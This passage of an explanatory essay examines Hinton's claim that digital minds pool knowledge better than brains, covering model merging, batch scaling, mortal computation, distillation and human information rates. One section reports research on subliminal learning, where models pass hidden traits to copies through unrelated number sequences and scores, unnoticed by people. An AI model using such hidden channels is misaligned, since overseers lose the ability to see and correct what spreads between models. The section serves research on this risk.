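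Larger models also merge more easily. In *Model Merging Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025), the average loss after merging nine specialists fell from 0.739 for models with half a billion weights to 0.430 for models with 32 billion. Larger models have a lower loss anyway, but they also needed fewer specialists to get close to their best result. Charles and colleagues found the same tendency in pretraining, and Ainsworth and colleagues found it in wider image networks. One possible reason is that a larger network has more room to store different skills in different weights. If the trend continues, merging should become easier as models grow.

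### How many copies are worth having

When copies share gradients, adding more of them increases the batch size, the amount of data used in each training step. *Power Lines* (2025) explains that as long as the batch is small, doubling it halves the number of steps needed to reach a given loss. Twice as many copies therefore finish in half the time. Beyond a critical batch size, enlarging the batch no longer improves each step enough to justify the extra data.

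A gradient computed from a few examples is only an estimate. Suppose the true gradient for a weight is 0.3, but the gradients from individual examples vary around it with a standard deviation of 3. An average over 100 examples has a typical error of 0.3, as large as the gradient itself. Over 10,000 examples the error falls to 0.03, and the direction is almost certain. A million examples would make the estimate ten times more precise again, but this would barely help, because the model can move only a limited distance before the gradient changes and has to be measured again.

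*An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training* (2018), by McCandlish and colleagues, predicts the critical size by dividing the variance of the gradients by the square of the true gradient. In the example, that gives 9/0.09, or 100. Across many tasks, they found critical sizes from 20 examples to more than 10 million. Merrill and colleagues measured the critical size directly, because the formula relies on assumptions that language-model training doesn't meet. They took partly trained models, continued training each with several batch sizes, and looked for the largest batch that didn't noticeably raise the loss after 2 billion tokens.

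The critical batch size was close to zero at the start of training, rose quickly and levelled off at around 4,096 documents of 4,096 tokens each, or about 17 million tokens. It was similar for models with 1 billion and 7 billion weights. The formula of McCandlish and colleagues underestimated it by several orders of magnitude. Merrill and colleagues then started with small batches and enlarged them as the critical size grew, and trained a model to a slightly lower loss than before in 43 per cent fewer steps.

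The critical batch size also depends on how much data the model trains on. *Power Lines* cites an earlier estimate that, for *D* training tokens, it is 22.91 × *D*^0.47 tokens. For 10.4 billion training tokens, this gives about 1.2 million. *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026) trained models on that many tokens and found that the best achievable loss varied by less than 0.001 for batches between 256,000 and 1 million tokens, and by no more than 0.004 at 2 million. The estimate is therefore roughly right or somewhat low in this case.

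For a trillion training tokens, the formula gives a critical batch size of 10 million tokens. If each copy handled 10,000 tokens per step, a thousand copies would fill the batch, and training would take 100,000 steps. With ten times as much text, about 3,000 copies would be useful, but the number of steps would rise to about 340,000. These figures extrapolate a long way from a model with 302 million weights, but they illustrate that some learning has to happen in sequence, because each step depends on the weights the previous one produced. Merging less often loosens this constraint somewhat, since Charles and colleagues found that DiLoCo tolerates much larger batches than gradient sharing does.

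Adding copies still brings diminishing returns with DiLoCo. Douillard and colleagues varied the number of copies and gave each one its own share of the text, so more copies also meant more data. Perplexity fell from 16.23 with one copy to 15.18 with four, 15.02 with eight and 14.91 with 16, but was 14.96 with 64. Going from one copy to four saved about 0.1 bits per token, while going from four to 64 saved only another 0.02. *Model Merging Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* reports a similar pattern for specialists, with the first five or six bringing 85 to 90 per cent of the available gain.

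Even perfect merging would not remove the diminishing returns to data. Part of a model's loss is irreducible, because no predictor can foresee everything people write. The rest usually falls as a power of the amount of data. If the exponent is −0.3, a thousand times as much data leaves about one eighth of this reducible loss (1000^(−0.3) ≈ 0.126). If the exponent is −0.1, about half remains.

Charles and colleagues estimated an exponent of about −0.095 for the total loss of models that grew in step with their data. On that estimate, making both the model and its data a thousand times larger would reduce the loss to 52 per cent of its original value and take about a million times as much computation. The formula has no term for irreducible loss, so it can't hold indefinitely.

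A single model that read everything would face the same diminishing returns. But a thousand copies can read in one day what would take one copy nearly three years. How much the copies add depends on what they read. The power laws describe the effect of adding more text of much the same kind, so a thousandth copy that reads more ordinary web pages adds very little. A copy that studies a subject missing from all the others' data could add much more, provided that the merge preserves what it learned. Ainsworth and colleagues asked in 2022 whether merging makes models forget rare examples, and left the question open.

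## Why a brain's learning is tied to its own hardware

Averaging weights works for copies of a model because they have the same units in the same places, and because a computer can read and overwrite any weight. Brains lack both features. When one person learns chemistry and another learns law, nobody knows how to find all the changes that learning chemistry made in the first person's brain, let alone add them to the second's.

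### Three obstacles to merging brains

A human brain has about 86 billion neurons. Genes set the general plan of the wiring, but chance and experience determine the details, so even identical twins' brains don't match neuron for neuron. When two artificial networks have the same units in a different order, reordering the units can align them. This doesn't work for two brains, because they differ in how many cells they have and how those cells are connected.

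The roundworm *C. elegans* is an exception. An adult hermaphrodite has exactly 302 neurons, and biologists have named each one and can find its counterpart in any other worm. Two worms still can't pool what they have learned, because no instrument can read the strengths of all the connections between one worm's neurons and write them into the other.

Every number in a computer's memory has an address, but synapses, the junctions where one neuron passes signals to another, have none. A synapse's strength depends on physical details such as its size and the number of receptor molecules on the receiving side. To map synapses in bulk, researchers slice up a dead brain and photograph the slices with an electron microscope. The FlyWire project's 2024 map of an adult fruit fly's brain took about 7,000 slices and covers some 50 million synapses. A human brain has about two million times as many.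 Changing synapses' strengths would be even harder than mapping them. Nobody knows how to build a device that could find and adjust a million synapses a second, and even that device would need about three years to adjust the 100 trillion in a human brain.

The effect of a synapse also depends on the cells around it. *The brain as a blueprint* (Etter, 2025) describes inhibitory cells that filter a neuron's inputs by acting on its dendrites, the branches that receive most of its inputs. When something important happens, such as a reward, cells of another type inhibit these inhibitory cells and let the inputs through. This gating also helps determine when a synapse can change. Suppose a synapse raises a neuron's activity by 0.4 when the gate is open and by almost nothing when it is closed. Anyone who copied only the synapse's strength into another brain, where different cells control the gate,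 couldn't predict its effect there.

A weight in an artificial network depends on its neighbours too, but in identical copies of a model the neighbours are the same.

### Mortal computation

Hinton coined the term mortal computation in a 2022 paper about learning on hardware whose parts vary in unknown ways. Kleiner (2024), in *Consciousness qua Mortal Computation*, quotes Hinton's explanation that the learned weights "are only useful for that specific hardware instance".

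Kleiner also gives a formal definition, in which a computation is immortal if it can be built from a set of reference computations by running them in some order and feeding the results of some into others. Any system that can run the computation must then be able to perform everything in the reference set. If no such set exists, the computation is mortal. For a digital chip, the reference set is its instruction set, a list of basic operations such as adding two numbers or fetching one from memory. Two chips that carry out the same instructions can run the same program, even if they differ in size, speed and layout.

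This definition leaves open what a mortal computation is, and Kleiner finds two ways to read Hinton. A mortal computation may be an ordinary one that outsiders don't fully know because nobody has measured the device's quirks. In that case, with good enough measurements, the knowledge could be moved to other hardware. Alternatively, a mortal computation may have properties that no program has.

Research on analog computers, which represent numbers by physical quantities such as voltages, suggests that a digital computer could in principle do what a brain does, though it might need enormous computing resources. An idealised analog machine with infinite precision could solve problems that no digital computer can. But Ulmann, Bournez and colleagues (2026) explain in *Analog and hybrid computing in the 21st century* that an analog machine loses this extra power if it has to tolerate small disturbances,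 and can then compute exactly what a digital computer can. Brains are noisy, so they can hardly depend on infinite precision.

Kleiner argues that if consciousness is a computation and some conscious animal can't run programs, then consciousness must be a mortal computation rather than a program. This would count against today's AI being conscious. The main reply is that a program might also be able to carry out a mortal computation, a possibility Kleiner leaves open.

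*Mortal Computation* (Ororbia and Friston, 2023) extends Hinton's idea from stored knowledge to survival. Like an organism, their mortal computer has to maintain itself, and that need shapes what it perceives, learns and does. They concede that tying software to the fate of its hardware looks like a disadvantage, because nobody can copy the software, but they expect it to save a lot of energy and make hardware cheaper. They also suggest that general intelligence may require the drive to persist. This is their weakest suggestion, because language models have become very capable without having to maintain themselves.

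### What the brain gets in return

An analog network uses less energy because its circuits multiply and add directly. A voltage can represent a unit's activity, and a component's conductance (how easily it lets current through) can represent a weight. The current through the component is the product of the two, and currents add where wires meet. Voltages of 0.2 and 0.5 applied to conductances of 3 and 2 give currents of 0.6 and 1.0, which join to make 1.6. A digital chip performs roughly 256 one-bit operations (16 × 16) to multiply two 16-bit numbers, and each must produce a definite 0 or 1. Producing these definite values takes energy, but it also removes small disturbances at every step, so errors don't build up over billions of steps.

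Ororbia and Friston say that moving data, such as a network's weights, between a processor and separate memory chips takes nearly 100 times as much power as doing arithmetic on it. A synapse stores a connection's strength and applies it in the same place, so a brain avoids this transfer.

However, a chip can compute inside its memory without being mortal. The gears to ascension (2023) argues in *Hinton*, a LessWrong discussion of one of Hinton's talks, that computing in memory, rather than mortality, provides the benefits Hinton hopes for. If so, engineers could get much of the energy saving and still copy the weights. Mortal chips could still be cheaper to make, since a device that learns to use its own flaws doesn't have to match a specification.

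Energy per task is a fairer measure than Hinton's comparison of 30 watts for a brain with a megawatt for digital systems, because a data centre serves many people at once. *TokWatt* (Bahi, 2026) collected 134 published estimates of the energy AI systems use for various tasks. The table converts three of its figures into the time a brain, which runs on about 20 watts, could run on the same energy.

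| Task | Energy | Equivalent time for a 20-watt brain |
|---|---|---|
| Short chatbot answer | 0.34 watt-hours | 1 minute |
| Answer after long reasoning | 4.7 watt-hours | 14 minutes |
| One task given to a coding agent | 150 watt-hours | 7.5 hours |

These figures are rough. Estimates for reasoning answers range from 1.1 to 34 watt-hours, and the figure for coding agents comes from a few analysts. Still, if the coding task would take a programmer a full working day, the agent uses about as much energy as the programmer's brain, and the rest of the programmer's body uses several times more.

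The difference is enormous in training. The largest training run so far drew more than 100 megawatts, according to Poleg's *Frontier training power draw*, a chart based on Epoch AI's data. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) reports that the final training run of xAI's Grok 4 used as much energy as a town of 4,000 Americans uses in a year. It also reports that companies use many times as much computation on experiments and abandoned models as on final runs. The power needed to train a leading model has roughly doubled every year, and Epoch AI expects the largest runs of 2030 to draw 4 to 16 gigawatts.

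A training run that drew 100 megawatts for 100 days would use 240 gigawatt-hours, which is what nearly 70,000 brains, at 20 watts each, would use in their first twenty years. But developers only have to do the run once and can then make any number of copies of the model, while every new brain has to learn from the beginning. All the world's AI computing drew tens of gigawatts in mid-2026, according to Ostrovsky, and eight billion brains draw about 160 gigawatts. The brain's low power use is therefore a big advantage for a single learner, but a much smaller one when many users share what a model learned.

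### Learning without a model of the hardware

Backpropagation is poorly suited to training low-power analog hardware because it requires an exact model of how each unit responds. To calculate how an early weight affects the final answer, it multiplies together the effects of all the later layers, so errors in the model can compound. Suppose a signal can take either of two routes through ten layers, and the software models both as having the same effect. If every unit on one route is 10 per cent stronger than modelled and every unit on the other is 10 per cent weaker, the first route has more than seven times the effect of the second (1.1¹⁰ ÷ 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 7.4). The software would then adjust the weights in the wrong proportions.

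One remedy is to measure the effects on the device itself. *Beyond Silicon* (2026) explains that some chips that compute with light can do this by sending light backwards through the circuit, which takes every defect into account. The method still needs precise measurement and stable control of the light.

Brains can't easily send signals backward through the same connections, because synapses generally carry signals one way. Separate backward connections would need the same strengths as the forward ones, and Etter notes that there is no biological evidence for such precise symmetry. The match may not have to be exact, though. In feedback alignment, the backward connections have fixed random strengths, and the forward connections gradually adjust until the random feedback becomes useful.

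Hinton proposed the forward-forward algorithm in the paper that introduced mortal computation. Each layer receives real and false examples, and adjusts its own weights so that its units are very active for real examples and barely active for false ones. No error signal has to travel back through the network. *Synthetic Benchmarks Overstate Forward-Forward Scaling* (2026) reports 91.8 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10, which has ten categories of image, but only 48.2 per cent on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200.

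The method falls further behind backpropagation as networks get deeper. Wu, Liu and Chen (2026), in *The Price of Locality*, give two reasons. All the layers change at once, so each layer's inputs keep shifting while it learns. Deeper layers also come to respond to different inputs in increasingly similar ways, so adding layers helps little.

Equilibrium propagation has come closer to backpropagation. It uses a system that settles into a low-energy state, as a marble settles at the bottom of a bowl. The system settles on an answer, the trainer nudges its output slightly towards the right one, and the system settles again. Each weight then changes according to the local difference between the two settled states. For very small nudges, this gives the same gradient as backpropagation. A physical system would produce that gradient through its own response, so nobody would need to model the hardware.

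In *Training a Predictive Coding Network on ImageNet using Equilibrium Propagation*, Kerjan, Høier and Scellier (2026) used a version of this method to train a ten-layer network on the full ImageNet collection. The network's top five guesses missed the right label 13.23 per cent of the time, compared with 12.2 per cent with backpropagation. But they simulated the network on ordinary digital chips and don't know whether hardware could efficiently settle in the same way. Physical devices that learn by such methods are still very small.

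For language models, the best evidence comes from *SOLO* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which split networks of up to 2 billion weights into two or four modules and blocked gradients between them. Each module learned by predicting the next token, using a copy of the whole network's output layer. For the largest model, perplexity was 21.57 with two modules and 22.21 with four, compared with 20.93 with backpropagation throughout, and average test scores were within a point. Each module was six or twelve layers deep and still learned using ordinary gradients on digital chips. The results therefore show that language models can learn without a gradient running through the whole network, but not that they could learn on hardware with unknown flaws.

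These results narrow but don't close the gap that Hinton's fourth premise describes. A learning rule that matched backpropagation on analog hardware would help each device learn better, but it would not make the devices' weights interchangeable.

### How sharp the division is

Some analog chips can already share weights. Engineers train a network digitally, measure how a particular chip differs from its specification, and adjust the settings to compensate. They can also model the chip's flaws during training. *Hardware-Aware Model Design and Training of Silicon-based Analog Neural Networks* (2026) describes a design in which weights act more strongly than intended when inputs overlap in time. Once the training software modelled this distortion, the analog network was as accurate as an ideal one.

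Training with the real chip in the loop is even more accurate, according to *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025), but slow when engineers have limited access to the chip. Distillation is another option, since one device can learn to imitate another's outputs without access to its weights.

Calibration can correct only for flaws that engineers have measured. The more a network relies on unmeasured quirks, the less useful its weights are on another chip. Mortality is therefore a matter of degree and depends partly on how good the measuring instruments are.

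Digital copies don't operate identically, because computers keep a limited number of digits and the order of a calculation can change the result. In the common 64-bit format, (10¹⁶ + 1) − 10¹⁶ gives 0, while (10¹⁶ − 10¹⁶) + 1 gives 1. Two chips that add the same numbers in a different order can therefore compute slightly different gradients, or even produce different words. But a computer can copy the stored weights without error, so the copies can always return to exactly the same state. Google's experiments with copies that train at their own speeds showed that merging also tolerates much larger differences.

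Nobody can scan a human brain in anything close to the detail needed to copy it, and a wiring map alone would miss much of what determines a synapse's effect. Hinton argues that even with a detailed enough scan, a system that has learned to use its own errors won't behave the same way in a copy. The gears to ascension accepts that the copy would be inexact, but suggests improving it by training it to imitate the original.

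If someone managed to scan a person's brain and simulate it on digital computers, the simulated mind would have the advantages Hinton attributes to digital minds. Its copies would start out identical, so they could study different subjects and perhaps merge afterwards by averaging their connection strengths, although nobody knows whether averaging would work on a simulated brain. Scans of two different people couldn't be merged this way, because their neurons wouldn't correspond. The simulation would also use more power than the original brain, because digital hardware would have to calculate all the quirks that are physically built into the brain.

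## How much knowledge passes through language and imitation

Since nobody can merge two brains, people pass on what they know by talking, writing and showing one another how things are done. Learners must then adjust the connections in their own brains until they can produce similar words and actions. Hinton calls this kind of education "a slow and painful process". AI developers do something similar when they train one network to imitate another, a method called distillation. It works even between networks whose weights don't correspond, and the teacher network can give its student much more information than its answers alone.

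### Learning from a teacher's probabilities

A network that sorts pictures gives every possible label a probability. Shown a BMW, it might give "garbage truck" a tiny probability and "carrot" a far smaller one. *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) uses this example to explain why a student network can learn from the probabilities a teacher network gives to wrong answers. An ordinary label identifies the picture only as a BMW, while the teacher's probabilities also reflect what it has learned about which things look alike.

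When a teacher network is confident, the probabilities it gives to wrong answers can be too small to affect a student's training much. It might give one handwritten 2 a one-in-a-million chance of being a 3 and a one-in-a-billion chance of being a 7. Hinton and colleagues therefore raise the "temperature". A network computes a score *zᵢ* for each option and makes the probabilities proportional to exp(*zᵢ*/*T*), where the temperature *T* is normally 1. If 2, 3 and 7 were the only options, a temperature of 20 would change their probabilities to about 54, 27 and 19 per cent. The student learns to match these probabilities at the same temperature, then uses a temperature of 1 once trained.

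In an experiment by Hinton and colleagues, a large network made 67 errors on a test of handwritten digits. A smaller network made 146 errors when it learned from the correct labels alone, but only 74 when it also learned to match the large network's probabilities. The researchers then removed every 3 from a smaller network's training images. It at first missed many of the 3s in the test because it had learned that they were very rare. After the researchers corrected the single setting responsible, it recognised 98.6 per cent of them, although it had never trained on one. It had learned what a 3 looks like from the small probabilities of "3" that the large network gave to other digits. The researchers chose the size of the correction using the test itself, so the figure somewhat overstates the network's accuracy.

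Distillation can also combine networks that have no common starting point. Hinton and colleagues trained ten speech-recognition networks from different random weights, then trained a single network to match the average of their predictions. It kept more than 80 per cent of the ten networks' combined improvement in accuracy over a single network. Averaging their weights would almost certainly have failed because they had different starting points. In another test, a network trained on a teacher's probabilities for 3 per cent of the speech data came close to the accuracy of one trained on all of it. The benefit may be greatest for small students. *A Theoretical Analysis of Soft-Label vs Hard-Label Training in Neural Networks* (2024) finds that a network can need far fewer units to learn from probabilities than from labels.

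A language model assigns a probability to each of tens of thousands of possible next tokens, and a student model can learn from all of these probabilities. A human pupil hears the word the teacher says but not the others the teacher nearly chose, and gets only hints, such as a hesitation, of how sure the teacher was.

### How fast people take in information

Hinton's estimate of 100 bits for a spoken sentence is reasonable, if a little generous. Bergey and DeDeo (2024), in *From "um" to "yeah"*, used a language model to measure how surprising each word was in a large collection of recorded English conversations, given roughly the previous half-minute of speech. The average was about 4 bits per word and 13 bits per second. At these rates, a 100-bit sentence would have about 25 words and take seven to eight seconds to say.

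A widely cited study by Christophe Coupé and colleagues gives a figure three times as high, roughly 39 bits per second. CNRS's *Similar information rates across languages, despite divergent speech rates* (2019) reports that ten native speakers of each of 17 languages read 15 short texts aloud. Languages with more information per syllable were spoken more slowly, so all of them conveyed information at about the same rate. A language with 5 bits per syllable needs about eight syllables a second to reach that rate, while one with 8 bits needs about five.

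But this calculation predicts each syllable only from the one before it. Bergey and DeDeo point out that when someone says people should eat more fish because it provides healthy protein, the listener already expects the word "protein" before hearing it. Their lower figure is therefore the better estimate of how much a listener learns from the words, although it comes from casual conversation, and a dense lecture might convey more.

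In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, Zheng and Meister (2024) collected similar measurements for many activities and concluded that people operate at about 10 bits per second. An expert typist makes ten keystrokes a second, and English contains about 1 bit per character, so the typist produces about 10 bits a second. A memory champion memorised the order of a pack of cards in 12.74 seconds. A pack has about 2²²⁶ possible orders, so the champion took in about 226 bits, or about 18 bits a second.

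| Activity | Bits per second |
|---|---|
| Memorising binary digits for five minutes | 5 |
| Typing English | 10 |
| Inspecting a Rubik's cube before solving it blindfolded | 12 |
| Listening to English | 13 |
| Memorising a pack of cards | 18 |
| Reading English | 28–45 |

The receptors in one eye can transmit about 1.6 billion bits per second, so the brain discards nearly everything it receives. Zheng and Meister's rates include only information that affects the task. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) gives the example of a typist who presses a key slightly harder. The extra force doesn't change the text, so it isn't counted.

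Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist, objected in The New York Times (2024) that the estimate leaves out the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a trip. Including them, he said, would give "a vastly higher bit rate". Zheng and Meister reply to a related objection, that the brain learns a great deal unconsciously, with an experiment on kittens raised among vertical stripes. The kittens' brains adapted to a world in which lines covered 40 degrees of orientation instead of 180, a change of only log₂(180/40), or about 2 bits. This reply is weak because it covers one very simple regularity and leaves open how much a child absorbs while learning to recognise faces or catch a ball. The objection matters less for lessons and conversation, which are conscious tasks, and Sauerbrei called the argument "pretty airtight" for those.

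At 10 bits per second, a person who lived for a century and never slept would take in about 32 billion bits, or just under 4 gigabytes. The genome adds less than 1 gigabyte. It has about 3 billion bases, and each is one of four kinds, so it can hold at most 2 bits per base, or about 6 billion bits. Its contribution to the brain must be much smaller, since many bases have nothing to do with the brain. Parents pass on their genes by nearly exact copying, much as a computer copies a file, but the genes don't contain the chemistry or law the parents learned.

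Zheng and Meister estimate that a brain's synapses could store about 50 terabytes, some 10,000 times as much as the genome and a lifetime of learning could supply. They suggest that the brain has room to store information very inefficiently. If unconscious learning supplies much more information than they think, some of the extra space may be in use. Neither possibility would change how fast a teacher can pass on knowledge through speech.

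### How much news a trillion bits can contain

Hinton compares the 100 bits in a sentence with the trillion bits that copies of a large model exchange, a ratio of ten billion to one. This comparison isn't fair, because the 100 bits measure only what is new to the listener, while the trillion bits are the full length of the message. A fair comparison would count only the information that is new to the copy receiving it.

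A gradient depends on the model's current weights and the text it was computed from. When copies share gradients, the receiving copy already has the same weights, so only the text is new to it. If it were sent the text instead, it could compute the gradient itself, so the gradient can't contain more new information than the text does. This follows from the data processing inequality, a result in information theory which states that no calculation can add information to the data it starts from.

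The copies can also compress the text using the model they share. At a loss of 3 bits per token, a million tokens compress to 3 million bits. A trillion-bit gradient computed from those tokens therefore contains at most 3 million bits of new information, and is over 300,000 times as long as it needs to be.

Much of this news won't be useful either, since some of it is arbitrary detail, such as a minor character's name. Averaging many gradients also discards some of what each contained. The volunteers who trained Covenant-72B sent only about a fifth of a bit per weight, and their copies still merged, which suggests that full gradients contain a lot of redundancy.

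Copies send gradients anyway because doing so saves computation. Suppose a thousand copies each train on a million tokens. If they exchanged only the text, every copy would have to process a billion tokens to learn from all of it. Exchanging gradients lets each copy process only its own million and receive the results of the rest. Information theory doesn't measure this saving, because it treats whatever a receiver could calculate as already known. For example, the prime factors of a 600-digit number give no new information to someone who has the number, however much computing it takes to find them.

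The difference is even greater in reinforcement learning. Suppose a copy works on a programming task for hours and finally passes the test. Another copy with the same weights, software and random numbers could repeat the attempt exactly, so the first copy's gradient gives it almost no new information. But the gradient lets the second copy learn from the attempt without spending hours repeating it.

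Hinton's comparison therefore doesn't measure how much information the copies give one another. His more modest claim in the University of Bristol abstract, that digital minds share information millions of times more efficiently, is easier to defend. Suppose a thousand copies each process 10,000 tokens a second and share gradients every second. At 3 bits per token, the group learns from up to 30 million bits of new information a second, about 2.3 million times the rate of conversation. That ratio combines a factor of about 2,300 from each copy's reading speed with a factor of 1,000 from the number of copies, and it doesn't depend on the length of the message.

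The calculation also shows that people fall behind in the learning itself. A library can send someone a textbook in seconds, but each reader needs weeks to learn what is in it. Genewein and colleagues observe that today's language models can take in several books in seconds. Even if people could read that fast, each of them would still have to do all the learning separately, while identical copies of a digital mind can divide it up.

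A machine that doesn't have the model yet can receive far more new information. If each weight holds one useful bit, copying a model with a trillion weights gives the machine about 30 times as much information as a person who never slept would take in in a century, by Zheng and Meister's estimate. A connection that carries 10 gigabits a second could deliver those trillion bits in less than two minutes. A newborn child can't receive knowledge this way and has to begin with what the genome provides.

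### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A model can pass a trait to a copy of itself through text that seems unrelated to that trait. Alex Cloud and colleagues discovered this effect in 2025 and named it subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes their method. They told a teacher model that it was obsessed with cats, then asked it to continue sequences of numbers such as "845, 778, 982". After training on the numbers alone, a copy of the same model became more likely to name the cat as its favourite animal, and sometimes began its answers with "Purrfect!" The effect appeared in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 and in smaller open models.

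Cloud and colleagues attributed this to the models' common starting point. A tiny model shows how it can work. It multiplies each of two inputs by its own weight and adds the results. Suppose the teacher and student begin with the same weights, and the teacher then acquires a trait when its first weight rises by 1. On an unrelated input of (1, 1), the teacher's output is now 1 higher than the student's. Training the student to match it raises both of the student's weights by 0.5, because both contribute equally to the output. On the input (1, 0), which tests for the trait, the student's output therefore shows half of the teacher's change, although the student never trained on that input. In a large student network that began with different weights from the teacher's, the same training would mostly adjust weights that play other roles.

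At first the effect seemed to depend on this common start, since Cloud and colleagues found no transfer between models that had begun from different weights. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) tested this more thoroughly in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, using the small open models Pythia and OLMo. The table shows how often a student preferred the teacher's animal more strongly than every comparison student did. The comparison students had learned from a teacher without the preference. For the students that exceeded all of them, the table also gives the median increase in the probability of naming that animal.

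| Teacher and student | Students above every comparison student | Median increase |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same initial weights, training data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different initial weights, data in the same order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different initial weights and order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| One Pythia and one OLMo model | 14% | 2.5 points |

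A common start is therefore not necessary, but in these experiments it made the effect much stronger. Part of the preference was encoded in how often the teacher used each number. When Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's sequences with random ones that used each number about as often, 40 to 92 per cent of the effect remained in Pythia, but only 5 to 36 per cent in OLMo.

Sharing the teacher's full probabilities helped a preference pass between different models. The student wrote the text, and the teacher supplied probabilities for each next token. A preference for bears passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairings, and identical models had no consistent advantage. But the teacher's probabilities include those for animal names, even where the text never mentions an animal. When Tang and colleagues removed the names from training in one version of the test, a preference that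 had passed from a small Pythia model to a larger one almost disappeared. A weaker effect remained between identical models.

Researchers still disagree about the mechanism. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) proposes that the student learns a steering vector, a direction in the network's internal activity that pushes its answers towards the trait. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes the effect to LoRA, a method that trains a small add-on instead of all the weights. LoRA can't be the whole explanation, because Tang and colleagues also found the effect when they trained all of Pythia's weights.

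Traits can also pass through scores and along chains of models. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a student trained only on its own texts, but a judge model with a hidden trait had scored them, and the student picked up the trait through the scores. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) finds that a student may pick up a related trait alongside the teacher's or instead of it. In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026), each model in a chain trained on the previous model's output. When a trait reached the first student, it faded only slowly down the chain.

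These experiments show that related models have a hidden channel between them, but not that it can carry much knowledge. Specifying one favourite animal out of a hundred takes less than 7 bits, yet in the standard set-up the student trains on 10,000 samples to acquire that preference. Nobody has used number sequences to teach a model organic chemistry. The effect matters more because copies could acquire one another's quirks without anyone noticing.

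### Whether a narrow channel has advantages

The computer scientist Neil Lawrence argues that people's slow communication helped make them intelligent. He defines a mind's embodiment factor as the ratio of its internal processing to its rate of input and output. This ratio is very high in humans, who can think about far more than they can say. They therefore have to model the world and other people in detail and use abstractions that convey a lot in a few words. Digital systems can exchange vast amounts of data, so Lawrence thinks they may never need such abstractions, or may form very different ones.

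This argument fits well with the idea that intelligence is compression. "Force equals mass times acceleration" takes well under 100 bits to say, yet it lets a student predict the motion of countless objects. A teacher can pass on so much in one sentence because someone has already found the short description. A gradient, by contrast, only adjusts one model's weights, and producing it doesn't require anyone to state the underlying principle.

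Some evidence suggests that processing limits shape language. Futrell and Hahn (2025), in *Linguistic structure from a bottleneck on sequential information processing*, simulated codes that keep predictive information low. Predictive information is how much the earlier part of a message reveals about the later part, so it roughly measures how much a listener has to keep in mind to predict what comes next. The codes divided messages into parts that resemble words and phrases, each expressing features that tend to vary independently of the others. A code for coloured shapes, for instance, might have one word for the colour and another for the shape. Real languages also have low predictive information, from their sounds to their grammar. This supports Lawrence's view that a bottleneck produces structure, but it concerns the form of language and doesn't show that people reason better because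 they speak slowly.

Genewein and colleagues accept that limited bandwidth may be an advantage to some degree, but reply that large models trained on human data seem able to understand human abstractions and reason with them. They consider it unclear whether this fully solves the problem. Hinton's account of compression suggests another reply. If models have too few weights to memorise what they read, this may encourage abstraction as effectively as limited bandwidth does. Lawrence's argument would be stronger against systems that learned mainly from raw sensor data, because people would not have done any of the abstracting for them.

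## Whether deployed AI systems pool their experience today

Copies of a model share gradients while its developer is training it. Once the developer releases the model, its weights normally stay fixed, so a chatbot can hold millions of conversations at once without its copies learning anything lasting from them. The conversations can still improve a later model if the developer trains on them. This usually takes months, but a few products now retrain several times a day.

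### What happens during a conversation

A copy writes an answer by repeatedly passing the conversation forward through its layers and picking the next token. It doesn't run backpropagation, so it has no gradient to send to the other copies. If a user corrects a mistake, the correction becomes part of the text the copy reads before its next reply. The copy can use it for the rest of the conversation, but a copy talking to someone else may still make the same mistake.

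Many chatbots seem to remember earlier conversations. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains that Anthropic's Claude does this by storing information about chats in a separate database and looking it up when needed. The article compares Claude with the hero of the film *Memento*, who can't form new memories and tattoos clues on himself.

Yann Dubois co-leads a team at OpenAI that works on the last stage of training. In a 2026 interview, transcribed by thetranscriptdesk in *Why AI Progress Suddenly Feels Real*, he said that a model is arguably more useful than most new employees on its first day in a company. But he said its usefulness then stays roughly constant, while the employees learn how the company works.

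Models learn from acting as well as from reading, but mostly before release. Developers train coding models by having them attempt tasks in simulated programming environments, and successful attempts by any copy change the weights that all copies use. Hinton's description of copies pooling their experience fits this stage well.

### From a conversation to a later model

Suppose someone shows a chatbot a quicker way to fix a common fault in washing machines. Before other users can benefit, the developer needs permission to use the conversation. It then has to store the conversation, remove personal details, choose it for a training set, and train, test and release a new model. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain write in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* that most providers release a new model only every few months.

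The table compares the rules in OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* with those in Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) and Anthropic's *How Do You Use Personal Data in Model Training?*

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Personal accounts | May train on conversations unless the user opts out | May train on conversations if the user's settings allow it |
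| Business customers | No training unless the organisation opts in | Separate commercial terms apply |
| Exceptions | Rating an answer lets OpenAI use the whole conversation, even after an opt-out | May also use conversations that users submit as feedback or that it flags for safety review |
| Personal details | Takes steps to reduce them before training | Removes the link to the user's identity, and filters or obscures sensitive data |

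If users give permission, Anthropic keeps their conversations for up to five years instead of 30 days, so one conversation could contribute to several generations of models. Users can delete a conversation to keep it out of future training, but deleting it can't undo its effect on a model already trained on it. Google also uses data from its Gemini apps to improve its AI models, and human reviewers see some of that data.

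These rules exclude much of the experience that would be most useful to pool. A model that works in a thousand companies could in principle learn what all of them know, but OpenAI leaves business conversations out of training by default.

### Products that retrain on their users

Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, has shortened the delay to hours. Its Tab model suggests a programmer's next edit and handles more than 400 million requests a day. In a simplified version of the training that Jackson and colleagues describe, the model gets a reward of 0.75 when a user accepts a suggestion, −0.25 when the user rejects it, and 0 when it shows nothing. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

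0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25.

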